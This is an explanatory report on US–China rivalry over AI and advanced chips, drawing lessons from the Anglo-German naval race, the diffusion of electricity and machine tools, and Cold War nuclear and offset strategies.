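# Great-power technology competition and military rivalry in advanced AI

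## What is great-power technology competition, and when did it return?

The United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) and in the advanced chips it runs on, and each plans for a possible war with the other. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. New US export controls took effect the same day. Export controls require a government licence to sell or supply listed goods or technology abroad. The new controls apply well beyond China's borders, covering advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI.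 He also said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The current competition has precedents. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914, the United States and the Soviet Union competed in almost every military technology during the Cold War, and the United States and Japan competed over chips and cars in the 1980s. Germany and the Soviet Union were possible enemies in war as well as technological rivals, while Japan was an American ally.

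### Terms for the rivalry

Great-power competition is lasting rivalry between the strongest states for military, economic and political advantage. The Cold War is the best-known case. Scholars disagree about which states count as great powers today. Stevenson (2019), in *SMA Quick Concepts Series*, says a great power must be able to project force around the globe and set the international agenda, and counts only the United States, China and Russia. The historian Brendan Simms, whose book Tod Lindberg reviewed for the Hudson Institute, judges states by their resources, reach, reputation and resilience, and considers deployable nuclear weapons vital. Four states meet Simms's criteria, while Japan, France, Germany, India and the European Union fall just short.

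Great powers competing in this way can still make deals like the one in Shenzhen. The foreword to Lynch's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2026), a volume from the US National Defense University, says great powers still cooperate but put strategic gain first. It also notes a change from the US-Soviet rivalry, in which the two countries traded little. China now accounts for close to a third of the world's manufacturing, and neither Washington nor Beijing can cut its trade with the other without weakening itself.

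A global military competitor is a state that can contest another's forces in many regions and in space, cyberspace and nuclear arms. The Soviet Union was one. Iraq in 1990 was a regional adversary because it had one of the world's largest armies but could not fight far from home. A military has to prepare differently for each kind of opponent, and the US Department of Defense made the same distinction in 2018, when it called deterring long-term strategic competitors "a fundamentally different challenge" from deterring regional adversaries.

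An arms race occurs when two or more states build up forces unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with their battleships. A country that buys more ships only because it has grown richer is not in an arms race. A security dilemma occurs when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a state may build a missile shield only to protect itself, but its rival can then no longer be sure of striking back after an attack, so it builds more missiles to get through the shield.

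A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A rocket, for example, can carry a satellite or a warhead. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, while rockets are only dual-use. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) compared AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine rather than to single weapons such as the missile or the tank. One of the article's examples is image recognition. Much the same task, finding and labelling objects in pictures, is involved in tagging holiday photographs and in sorting video from military drones, which was the purpose of the Pentagon's Project Maven.

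A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from being one now. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. No government can recall such a model once it has been released. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as an open-weight model in January 2025.

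Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure it as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips released in 2022. Compute matters to governments because chips are physical objects that officials can count and sometimes stop at a border.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats it as a spectrum, from using AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, which laboratories have done for years, to models that build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium Group's analysts think the latter is not yet possible but may be close.

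### How rivalry faded and came back

The Cold War ended in stages. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the Warsaw Pact disbanded in March 1991 and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. In the years that followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Great Power Competition* (2024), major states competed less openly in politics, ideology and arms. Some writers call this period the unipolar moment, because the United States was the only superpower left.

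The first Trump White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) complained of past "strategic complacency". It said the United States had cut its military to its smallest size since 1940 and had bought few new weapons for almost a decade. It also said American leaders had assumed that trade and membership of international institutions would make rivals friendlier.

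Chinese military planners had drawn a different lesson from 1991. That year a US-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army in six weeks, using stealth aircraft, precision-guided bombs and satellite navigation. Iraq's equipment was largely Soviet in design, and some of it was Chinese-made, so officers in Beijing could see roughly how their own forces would have fared. In 1993 the Chinese leadership told the military to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. Three years later, during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had few weapons that could threaten them. China bought Russian fighters, submarines and destroyers, and developed missiles to keep American ships and aircraft at a distance. Rapid economic growth paid for all this, and probably contributed as much to Chinese military power as any lesson from Iraq.

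For much of that time, the United States was focused on the long wars it fought in Afghanistan and Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. The Obama administration announced a "pivot" to Asia in 2011, but continued combat in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria kept it from fully carrying out the plan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere* (2026).

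Russia broke more openly with the order that the United States and its allies had built after 1945. It fought a short war with Georgia in 2008, and in early 2014 it seized Crimea from Ukraine. The seizure violated a central rule of that order, that states do not change borders by force.

The Congressional Research Service sees the first signs of renewed great-power competition in 2006–2008 and considers the change complete by 2014. Lynch gives similar dates, describing a drift into rivalry at the end of the 2000s that sharpened in the mid-2010s. The foreword to Lynch's volume argues that the competition never went away. In its account, the United States used its strength after the Cold War to expand the order it led, and China and Russia resisted from early on, though at first they also tried to accommodate American primacy. On that view, 2014 is when the rivalry became hard to overlook.

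AI became a declared national goal in the rivalry in 2017. That July China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council also wanted research results to move in both directions between civilian and military users. Although the plan is evidence of ambition more than of results, it put model research, industry and defence under a single programme. In September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a remark that Horowitz credits with bringing the subject to the forefront of international politics.

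The official American turn came within months. In December 2017 the White House named China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order in their own favour. It declared that "great power competition returned" after people had dismissed it as something from an earlier century. It also gave an account of how rivals had caught up:

> Adversaries studied the American way of war

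and then, the White House continued, invested in weapons aimed at American strengths. That matches the history of China's missile programme closely.

The White House had listed terrorist groups, North Korea and Iran alongside China and Russia as challengers, but the Pentagon ranked them. Its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy*, released on 19 January 2018, said on the first page that "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" was now the main concern of American security policy.

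The Department of Defense expected China to seek dominance in the Indo-Pacific first and to displace the United States globally later. It conceded that American forces, which for decades could generally deploy when and where they wanted, now faced a contest on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It listed AI, along with robotics and hypersonic weapons, among the technologies that would let the United States "fight and win the wars of the future". The department also recognized that private companies would make much of the progress in such dual-use technology, so rivals would have access to it too.

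Both documents are good evidence of when Washington changed its mind, but weaker evidence of what Beijing intended, because the American government was describing an opponent and arguing for a larger defence budget. They also illustrate the security dilemma. The White House set the goal of "overmatch", enough superiority that American soldiers "will never be in a fair fight". An American reader would see a promise to protect the troops, but Chinese planners had good reason to see a threat.

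The emphasis has since shifted more than once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration's strategies of October 2022 called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the military should measure itself, and described it as the only country that both wanted to remake the international order and was gaining the strength to do it. The second Trump administration softened the language. Its defence strategy of January 2026 made deterring China the second priority, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) quoted the strategy's call for deterrence "through strength, not confrontation". The competition over technology continued despite the softer tone. The same document still directed the Pentagon to maintain a favourable military balance in the Indo-Pacific, and ten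 months later the administration tightened its chip controls.

### Three contests that share the name "AI race"

Politicians and journalists usually call the technological side of this rivalry the AI race, though the word may not fit. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings podcast episode, addressed that question by discussing the two countries' differing AI strategies. Much of the confusion comes from using one word for three contests: to build the most capable models, to use AI across the economy, and to use it militarily. A country can lead in one while trailing in another.

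The contest for the most capable models looks most like a race. Observers can compare the best American and Chinese models and estimate how far one is behind the other, but they disagree about whether there is a finish line. Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic, a US developer of frontier models, and many advocates of strict controls argue that full recursive self-improvement could give the leader a decisive advantage, and that the United States has a limited time to use its larger stock of compute to get there. Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, and others regard self-improvement as another step in normal development. If they are right, a lead of some months brings some months of better products. The lead could be worth far more if Anthropic is right, and a government would then give up much more to protect it.

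The contest over economic use has no end point. It depends on how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well, and a country can achieve this with models somewhat behind the best. It can also win users abroad. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) identifies Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both governments' efforts to build AI partnerships. Open-weight models help the country that supplies them, because foreign companies can adopt them without buying access from an American laboratory. The foreword to Lynch's volume predicts that AI will be among the new leading sectors of the world economy, and describes a competition between state-driven, top-down innovation in China and market-driven, bottom-up innovation in the United States. Over decades, the result also affects military strength, because a large economy can fund large forces.

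Military use depends on whether armed forces reorganise around a new technology. Horowitz illustrates this with the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's best operator of battleships, saw carriers mainly as bases for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies transformed war at sea by using carriers as floating airfields, and Britain lost its advantage. By the same logic, the country with the best AI model could have a less effective army than its rival if its officers use the model only to do old tasks a little faster.

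How much a lead in AI models helps a country militarily depends on how easily the technology spreads. Horowitz argued that if military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will reach many armies quickly, and being first will bring little lasting advantage. If the most important uses come from secret military research, or if only the richest companies and states can afford the necessary compute, the leaders will pull further ahead. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for one task, which he expected to matter most for the following two decades. Today's general models have made that assumption outdated. His point about cost has held up better, since few companies can afford to train a frontier model, although open-weight releases then give everyone else much of the same capability.

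Governments sometimes treat these contests as separate. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" for AI supremacy. Export controls cannot separate the contests so neatly. A rack of advanced chips in a Malaysian data centre can train a new model one month, run a bank's customer service the next, and then sort through drone video for an army, so refusing an export licence for the chips affects all three contests.

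## What did the technology races before 1914 show?

In the decades before the First World War, Britain and Germany raced to build battleships while the industrial countries competed over electricity, machinery and chemicals. Britain won the battleship race, which is the usual warning about what happens when rivals arm against each other. The United States won the industrial contest, and its example suggests that a country can gain more from using a new technology widely than from inventing it.

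### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began the naval race in 1898, when the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a law approving a fleet of 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. The laws fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which the navy would replace each ship, so later parliaments could not easily stop the building. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. According to the historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), published in 1914-1918-online, that ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz thought the risk would push Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

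The plan relied on Britain having other enemies. France and Russia could take advantage if the Royal Navy lost too many ships in beating Germany. But Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and in between Japan sank most of Russia's fleet. Britain could then bring more of its ships home.

In February 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought. Earlier battleships carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. The Dreadnought had ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines made it faster than any battleship afloat. Some experts at the time thought it was worth two or three ordinary battleships. Britain had far more ordinary battleships than anyone else, but these were now second-rate, and Germany could begin building the new type from a nearly equal position. Britain still had a good reason to go first, because the American and Japanese navies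 were already planning ships with similar guns and the old fleet would soon have lost value anyway.

Tirpitz decided to match the new design. The navy law of 1906 provided for three large ships a year. According to History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*, the law of 1908 cut the service life of a battleship to 20 years, which made several old ships due for replacement at once. Germany would now start four large ships a year for four years.

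Britain, meanwhile, had slowed its naval building. Its Liberal government wanted money for social programmes and ordered only two capital ships in 1908–09. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament of reports that Germany was placing orders early. According to a letter in The Spectator (1909), Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts in April 1912 instead of 13 if it really was building ahead of its timetable. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, was more pessimistic, calculating that by December 1910 Germany would have 13 and Britain only ten (The Spectator, 1909). The government had planned to order four ships, and four more if necessary. Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the government ordered all eight.

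The alarm was mistaken. Germany had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service in April 1912, and reached 13 that autumn, as Tirpitz had told the Reichstag it would. (A battlecruiser had a battleship's guns but thinner armour and more speed.) At least one of the early orders was placed for an innocent reason, because a shipyard in Danzig had asked for its contract ahead of time to avoid laying off workers.

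British ministers knew Germany's long-term target because it was in a published law. In July 1910 one of them told the House of Commons exactly how many ships, including destroyers, the German fleet was meant to have in 1920 (Hansard, 1910). Ministers were much less sure how fast German shipyards were working. German firms had invested heavily in machinery and slipways, so they could have been speeding up construction in secret. Governments that watch a rival's AI programme have a similar problem, because they cannot learn what an unreleased model can do by counting the rival's chips.

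The eight ships were expensive. In March 1910 McKenna asked Parliament for £40.6 million for the navy, a total he called "gigantic" (Hansard, 1910). The government raised taxes to pay for both ships and pensions, and pushed the budget through a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. Germany spent about half as much on its navy and found even that hard to finance. In 1909–10 it borrowed to cover more than a quarter of its naval spending, because the Reichstag resisted new taxes and the country also had a very large army to pay for.

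The table compares the two sides. For 1914, the counts of finished battleships come from History of War, and the wider total comes from 1914-1918-online.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships ordered, 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| Capital ships ordered, 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| Naval budget, 1910–11 | £40.6 million | £20.8 million |
| Dreadnought battleships complete at the start of the war | 20 | 13 |
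| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers complete or under construction at the start of the war | 45 | 26 |

Germany had almost reached Tirpitz's target of two finished battleships for every three British ones, but it won none of the concessions he had expected. Britain had responded by building more ships and moving closer to France and Russia.

Britain and Germany tried to end their naval race. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin. Germany was ready to accept British superiority at sea if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war in which Germany was not the aggressor. The British government saw little reason to make concessions for a lead it already had, and a promise of neutrality would have weakened its ties with France. Tirpitz was pressing for another navy law and could block any deal that cut the fleet. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because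 neither side would sign an agreement that left it worse off. The new law passed that year and called for 41 battleships.

### Did the race help cause the war?

The timing of the naval race makes it a doubtful cause of the First World War, although many writers blamed it between the wars. By 1912 Britain had clearly won the race, and Germany was moving money from its navy to its army because it feared Russia. The crisis of July 1914 began in the Balkans, and the first powers to go to war, Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia and France, were all thinking mainly about armies.

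Bönker agrees that the race did not cause the decision for war, but argues that it contributed indirectly. It made the British and German publics hostile to each other and left diplomats less room to compromise. Defeat in the race also fed a panic among German leaders that their country was losing its place in the world, and Bönker considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. This last claim is hard to test because German leaders had other reasons to panic, above all the growth of the Russian army.

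Historians also disagree about how much the race mattered to Britain. Those who study German policy still treat the German fleet as a serious challenge. Many historians of the Royal Navy now play it down, pointing out that until after 1906 British planners worried more about France, Russia and the defence of a worldwide empire. The strongest case for an indirect effect is that the race influenced which side Britain took. If Britain had not spent a decade watching the German fleet grow, it might have hesitated longer before fighting alongside France. We cannot tell from one case whether arms races in general make war more likely, a question that political scientists have studied using statistics on many rivalries.

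### How the United States overtook Britain

While Britain and Germany competed to build battleships, the United States became the largest industrial economy in the world. By 1913 it made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, more than Britain and Germany put together. Its output per person also passed Britain's in the early 20th century.

The usual explanation for changes of this kind is the leading-sector theory. It holds that in every era a few new industries grow much faster than the rest, and the country that dominates them early earns large profits and becomes the leading power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* likens this view to a sprint, and quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's description of the way to become the leading power, a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

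Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding's diffusion theory holds that a country rises when it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy faster and more thoroughly than its rivals. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) summarizes the central claim as being that countries rise through broad adoption across many sectors rather than dominance in a few.

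The years before 1914 are a good test because the two theories predict different winners. Germany dominated chemicals, a leading sector of the time. Its firms made roughly nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes and employed the best research chemists. On the leading-sector theory, Germany should have replaced Britain in first place. The United States did so instead, although American chemists still went to Germany to study.

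Ding traces American success to machine tools, which cut and shape metal. American factories used them to make parts similar enough that workers could fit them together without filing each one by hand. The method began with guns and spread to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The same skills raised productivity in all of these industries, none of which was decisive alone.

This kind of spread needs many competent engineers, because a general-purpose technology has to be fitted to each factory's products, which is too much work for a few star inventors. A dye company, by contrast, can profit from a handful of brilliant chemists in one laboratory. From 1862 the US government gave land to the states to pay for colleges that would teach agriculture and engineering. These colleges, along with technical institutes, trained mechanical engineers in large numbers, and engineers' societies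 agreed on common standards for things like screw threads. A graduate could then move from one industry to another and apply much of the same knowledge.

Electric motors are another example of why adoption takes time. Factories had run their machines from one central steam engine, with shafts and belts carrying the power across the building. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. But the full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first practical generators.

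America's abundant coal, iron and oil, fast-growing population and huge market without internal tariffs could also explain its rise. Ding's theory explains why Germany's lead in chemistry did not bring it first place, but it does not prove that engineering colleges mattered more than the size of the market.

It is also a theory of economic power over decades, and the outcome of a war can depend on a lead in a single sector. In 1914 the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives. German chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and German industry scaled up the process quickly enough to keep the army supplied. Without its lead in chemistry, Germany might have run short of ammunition early in the war.

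### Electricity and military power

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, applied the same reasoning to armed forces. They used the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the way a technology such as electricity changes war, and argued that it differs from the arrival of a new weapon in three ways. It works through many small improvements across the military, it raises industrial output and so the number of weapons a country can make, and its largest effects come late.

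Electricity had all three features. Navies used it for searchlights, radio and firing guns. Even the dreadnought depended on electrical instruments, which let one control post work out the range and direct all the heavy guns together. The guns on older ships had fired independently. In industry, cheap electric power helped make mass production possible. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

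The delay was long even for the leaders. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets by 1900, but in 1914 the navy's worldwide network was still patchy. The German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. Resistance from officers explains part of the delay. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers disliked a device that let people on shore give orders to a captain at sea.

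Forecasters were bad at predicting which technologies would matter in war. Magazine writers around 1900 expected electric rays that would destroy armies. In 1904 the American naval officer Bradley Fiske thought radio had "no military usefulness whatever", even though he invented more than 130 devices and knew as much about military electricity as anyone.

The most disputed part of the argument is who benefits. Drezner expects general-purpose technologies to level the balance of power, much as Horowitz thought commercial AI might. Ding and Dafoe expect the opposite. They argue that although any army can buy a generator, only a country with a strong electrical industry can supply the technicians, spare parts and new ideas to use electricity everywhere.

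The evidence compares Britain and Russia. The Russian army paid for electrical research, trained specialists and bought a lot of equipment, and its electric mines were among the best in the world. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company, and relied on imports for important components. At Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians could not encrypt their radio messages properly.

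Russia was also much poorer than Britain, and that alone could explain the gap. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new weapon that did not need a broad industry behind it. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best designs matched foreign ones. So poverty and conservative officers did not hold Russia back in everything. The comparison helps, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one pair of countries and the Russian submarines relied on German engines.

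### Does the argument hold for AI?

Under the diffusion theory, the AI contest would be long and would depend more on how widely each country uses AI across its economy and armed forces than on who has the best model. On this view, Washington can learn more from how fast Chinese companies and armed forces adopt AI than from China's position on a benchmark. Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the slow phase might last until around the 2050s.

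That date is probably too late. Electricity needed power stations, cables and rebuilt factories, while AI runs on computers and networks that most armed forces already have. Ding and Dafoe allowed that countries may now adopt new technologies faster. Still, early military uses, such as Project Maven, which the Pentagon started about five years after the breakthroughs, are weak evidence against them. The British fleet had radio 12 years after Hertz's experiment, but widespread use still took decades.

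A more serious weakness of the argument is that it assumes people do the slow work of improving a technology and fitting it to each use. A dreadnought did not speed up the design of the next battleship. Britain put the first one into service in December 1906, and Germany followed in October 1909. Britain's lead of almost three years gave it no lasting security, because Germany could study the idea and afford to copy it. Recursive self-improvement would change that. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, a six-month lead could grow, whereas with older technologies the rival could have caught up.

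To gain the decisive advantage that Anthropic and others expect, the leader must also turn better models into a military capability that the rival cannot withstand, and do so before the rival steals the models, copies them or finds a defence. The pre-1914 cases give some reason for doubt on both counts, but none of them involved a technology that could improve itself.

AI could also shorten the delay in adoption. Ding and Dafoe advised armed forces to draw on a wide base of ordinary AI engineers and worry less about star researchers. If models can do much of the ordinary engineering, a country short of engineers could use compute to make up part of the shortage, and the country that leads in models might also lead in adoption. Models would help less with officers who resist a change that reduces their authority, as American captains did with radio.

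## How did the Cold War turn technology into military power?

For most of the Cold War the United States faced an enemy with a larger army and the means to destroy American cities. American presidents relied on technology to make up the difference. Their governments paid for most of the country's research, gave the armed forces first use of much of it, and tried to keep the results from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union matched the United States in rockets and nuclear weapons but fell far behind in computers, which the newest weapons of the 1980s depended on.

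### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. American intelligence officers had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. They had underestimated both Soviet physicists and spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, had given the Soviets so much detail that their first bomb was a close copy of the one that destroyed much of Nagasaki.

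Its monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the United States less influence than many Americans had expected. In June 1948 Stalin closed the road and rail routes into West Berlin. President Truman had only about 50 bombs, probably too few to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, and had sent most of the wartime army home. The bomb may have kept Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city, but nobody has been able to prove it.

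Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested an equivalent three years later. The American leads in atomic and hydrogen bombs therefore lasted three or four years, about as long as Britain's lead with the dreadnought.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal. The rocket worried Americans more than the satellite did, because a similar rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. Two months later the United States made its first attempt to launch a satellite, and the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

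President Eisenhower and Congress acted within a year. In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), with about $520 million, to fund ambitious projects that the army, navy and air force might have neglected or fought over. NASA, a civilian space agency, opened that October and took over most of ARPA's space work. NASA's spending rose from less than $150 million in the 1959 fiscal year to $5.9 billion in 1966, about 4.4 percent of all federal spending.

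Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, which put roughly a billion dollars over four years into student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Many members of Congress had long opposed federal money for education, but found it easier to vote for when it was presented as part of national defense. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, more than tripled in a year to about $134 million.

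After losing the space programme, ARPA put much of its effort into missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and, later, computer networks. On 29 October 1969, according to Leese (2023) in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*, ARPA-funded researchers linked a computer in Los Angeles to another more than 500 kilometres away in Menlo Park, which was the beginning of the internet.

Sputnik also led the United States to greatly overestimate the Soviet missile force. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but the flights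 were secret and had covered only part of the country. American satellites soon photographed much more of the Soviet Union, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true figure was probably about four, while the United States already had dozens.

The analysts calculated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. But Khrushchev had decided to wait for a better missile, because the first type took hours to fuel and stood on an exposed launch pad. British ministers had made much the same mistake in 1909, when they counted the battleships that German shipyards might be able to finish. Self-interest also affected the American estimates. The US Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest.

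Kennedy's government ordered about 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the gap had disappeared. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, secretly moved shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. It had to withdraw them, and the crisis led the two governments to set up a hotline. The Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. American analysts, who had overestimated Soviet missile numbers in 1958, repeatedly underestimated them during those years. The 1958 overestimate had helped to justify an American build-up that gave Soviet leaders good reason to expand their own forces.

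### The first offset strategy

An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's larger forces. Eisenhower adopted the first one, called the New Look, after the Korean War. It used nuclear weapons to counter the much larger Soviet land forces (Air Force Magazine, 2016).

Nuclear weapons were cheaper than soldiers. Eisenhower cut the defence budget by 40 percent between fiscal years 1952 and 1956, according to The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* (2014), although the end of the Korean War would have allowed a large cut anyway. Nuclear weapons also made up for poor aim. In 1944, half of the bombs that the US Eighth Air Force dropped landed more than about 3,500 feet from their targets, according to the Pentagon speech *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*. An atomic bomb could miss by that much and still destroy a factory or a tank division. The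 American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, including many battlefield shells, short-range rockets and mines.

That battlefield would have been Germany. In 1955 the NATO exercise Carte Blanche simulated a few days of nuclear strikes, and the planners estimated that about 1.7 million Germans would have died. The threat to use nuclear weapons also became less believable as the Soviet arsenal grew, because a president who carried it out to save West Germany could expect to lose American cities. According to former Defense Secretary William Perry, quoted in War on the Rocks, by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in nuclear weapons and had about three times as many conventional weapons.

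### Microchips and the second offset

Perry ran weapons development at the Pentagon from 1977 to 1981. In a talk published as *Perry on Precision Strike* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1997), he called the second offset strategy a necessity rather than a great leap of brilliance, because NATO could not build an army as large as the Warsaw Pact's. Under the strategy, sensors would find Soviet forces and precision weapons would hit them. Stealth aircraft, which are very hard for radar to detect, would carry some of the weapons.

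Cold War missiles and aircraft needed small, reliable computers. In 1962 the Pentagon and NASA bought practically every integrated circuit (chip) that American companies made, mainly for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. A chip cost about $50. Companies learned to make chips in quantity by filling these large orders, and by 1968 the price was a little over $2 and private customers were buying more than half of the output. The armed forces could now put a computer inside a missile such as the Tomahawk, which measured the height of the ground below it, compared the readings with a stored map and corrected its course. Radar aircraft used computers to pick out slow-moving tanks among the echoes from hills and trees. Engineers used computers to calculate how radar waves would bounce off a stealth aircraft, and the aircraft was so unstable that it needed computers to stay in the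 air.

ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, tried to combine these technologies in a project called Assault Breaker. War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* explains that the Soviet army planned to attack in several waves, with the later ones ready to advance through any gap in NATO's defences. Assault Breaker was meant to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar would find the tanks, a ground station would process the data and assign targets, and missiles would fly to the area and release small anti-tank munitions. Some earlier tests had gone badly, but in the last one the system scored five direct hits on five tanks. The tanks were standing still, so the test did not show how well the system would work in battle. The demonstrations cost a little more than $200 million, according to the Department of War.

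Officers resisted some of the new weapons, much as American captains had resisted radio. Perry took charge of the F-117 stealth aircraft because some in the air force doubted that stealth would work and wanted the money for ordinary fighters. Air force officers also thought Europe was too cloudy for guided bombs. Navy aircraft were often too heavy to land on a carrier with unused guided bombs aboard, so pilots dropped the expensive weapons into the sea. Assault Breaker never entered service as a single system, but the army and air force adopted its radar and missile technology and rewrote their plans around attacks far behind the front.

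Soviet officers took Assault Breaker seriously. According to Leese, they simulated it in a war game in 1979, before the final tests, and found that their plan for a war in Europe would fail if it worked as advertised. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, said that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987) found agreement across Soviet military writing that precision weapons could take on many of the tasks of nuclear weapons, at similar ranges, without spreading radioactivity over Soviet troops. Soviet officers also thought a conventional war was less likely to escalate than a limited nuclear one. The American strategy had therefore changed Soviet thinking before most of its weapons were in service.

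Soviet generals may have exaggerated some of that concern, since they, like American generals, could point to a frightening enemy when asking for more money. Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. Leese blames Ogarkov's constant demands for spending on conventional forces, while FitzGerald found no evidence of a dispute within the military over the new technology.

No war in Europe tested the second offset. The 1991 victory over Iraq was only a partial test, because Iraq was a far weaker opponent than the Soviet Union and most of the bombs American forces dropped were still unguided.

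### Why the Soviet Union fell behind in computing

In 1983 Ogarkov told Leslie Gelb, a former American official, that the Cold War was essentially over and the West had won. He said that small children in America played with computers, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. He thought the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms "until we have an economic revolution", and that this might require a political revolution too. Gelb published this account only in 1992, so the wording may not be exact.

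The numbers support Ogarkov. In 1972 Soviet factories made about 1,300 computers, compared with about 3,000 in Japan and more than 20,000 in the United States, according to *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a report by the CIA's Office of Economic Research. The Minsk-32, perhaps the most common Soviet machine for data processing, ran for an average of 20 hours before it failed, while American machines could run for several hundred. Yet Soviet engineers could design good computers. The BESM-6, a scientific computer from the 1960s, could add two numbers more than 20 times as fast as the Minsk-32.

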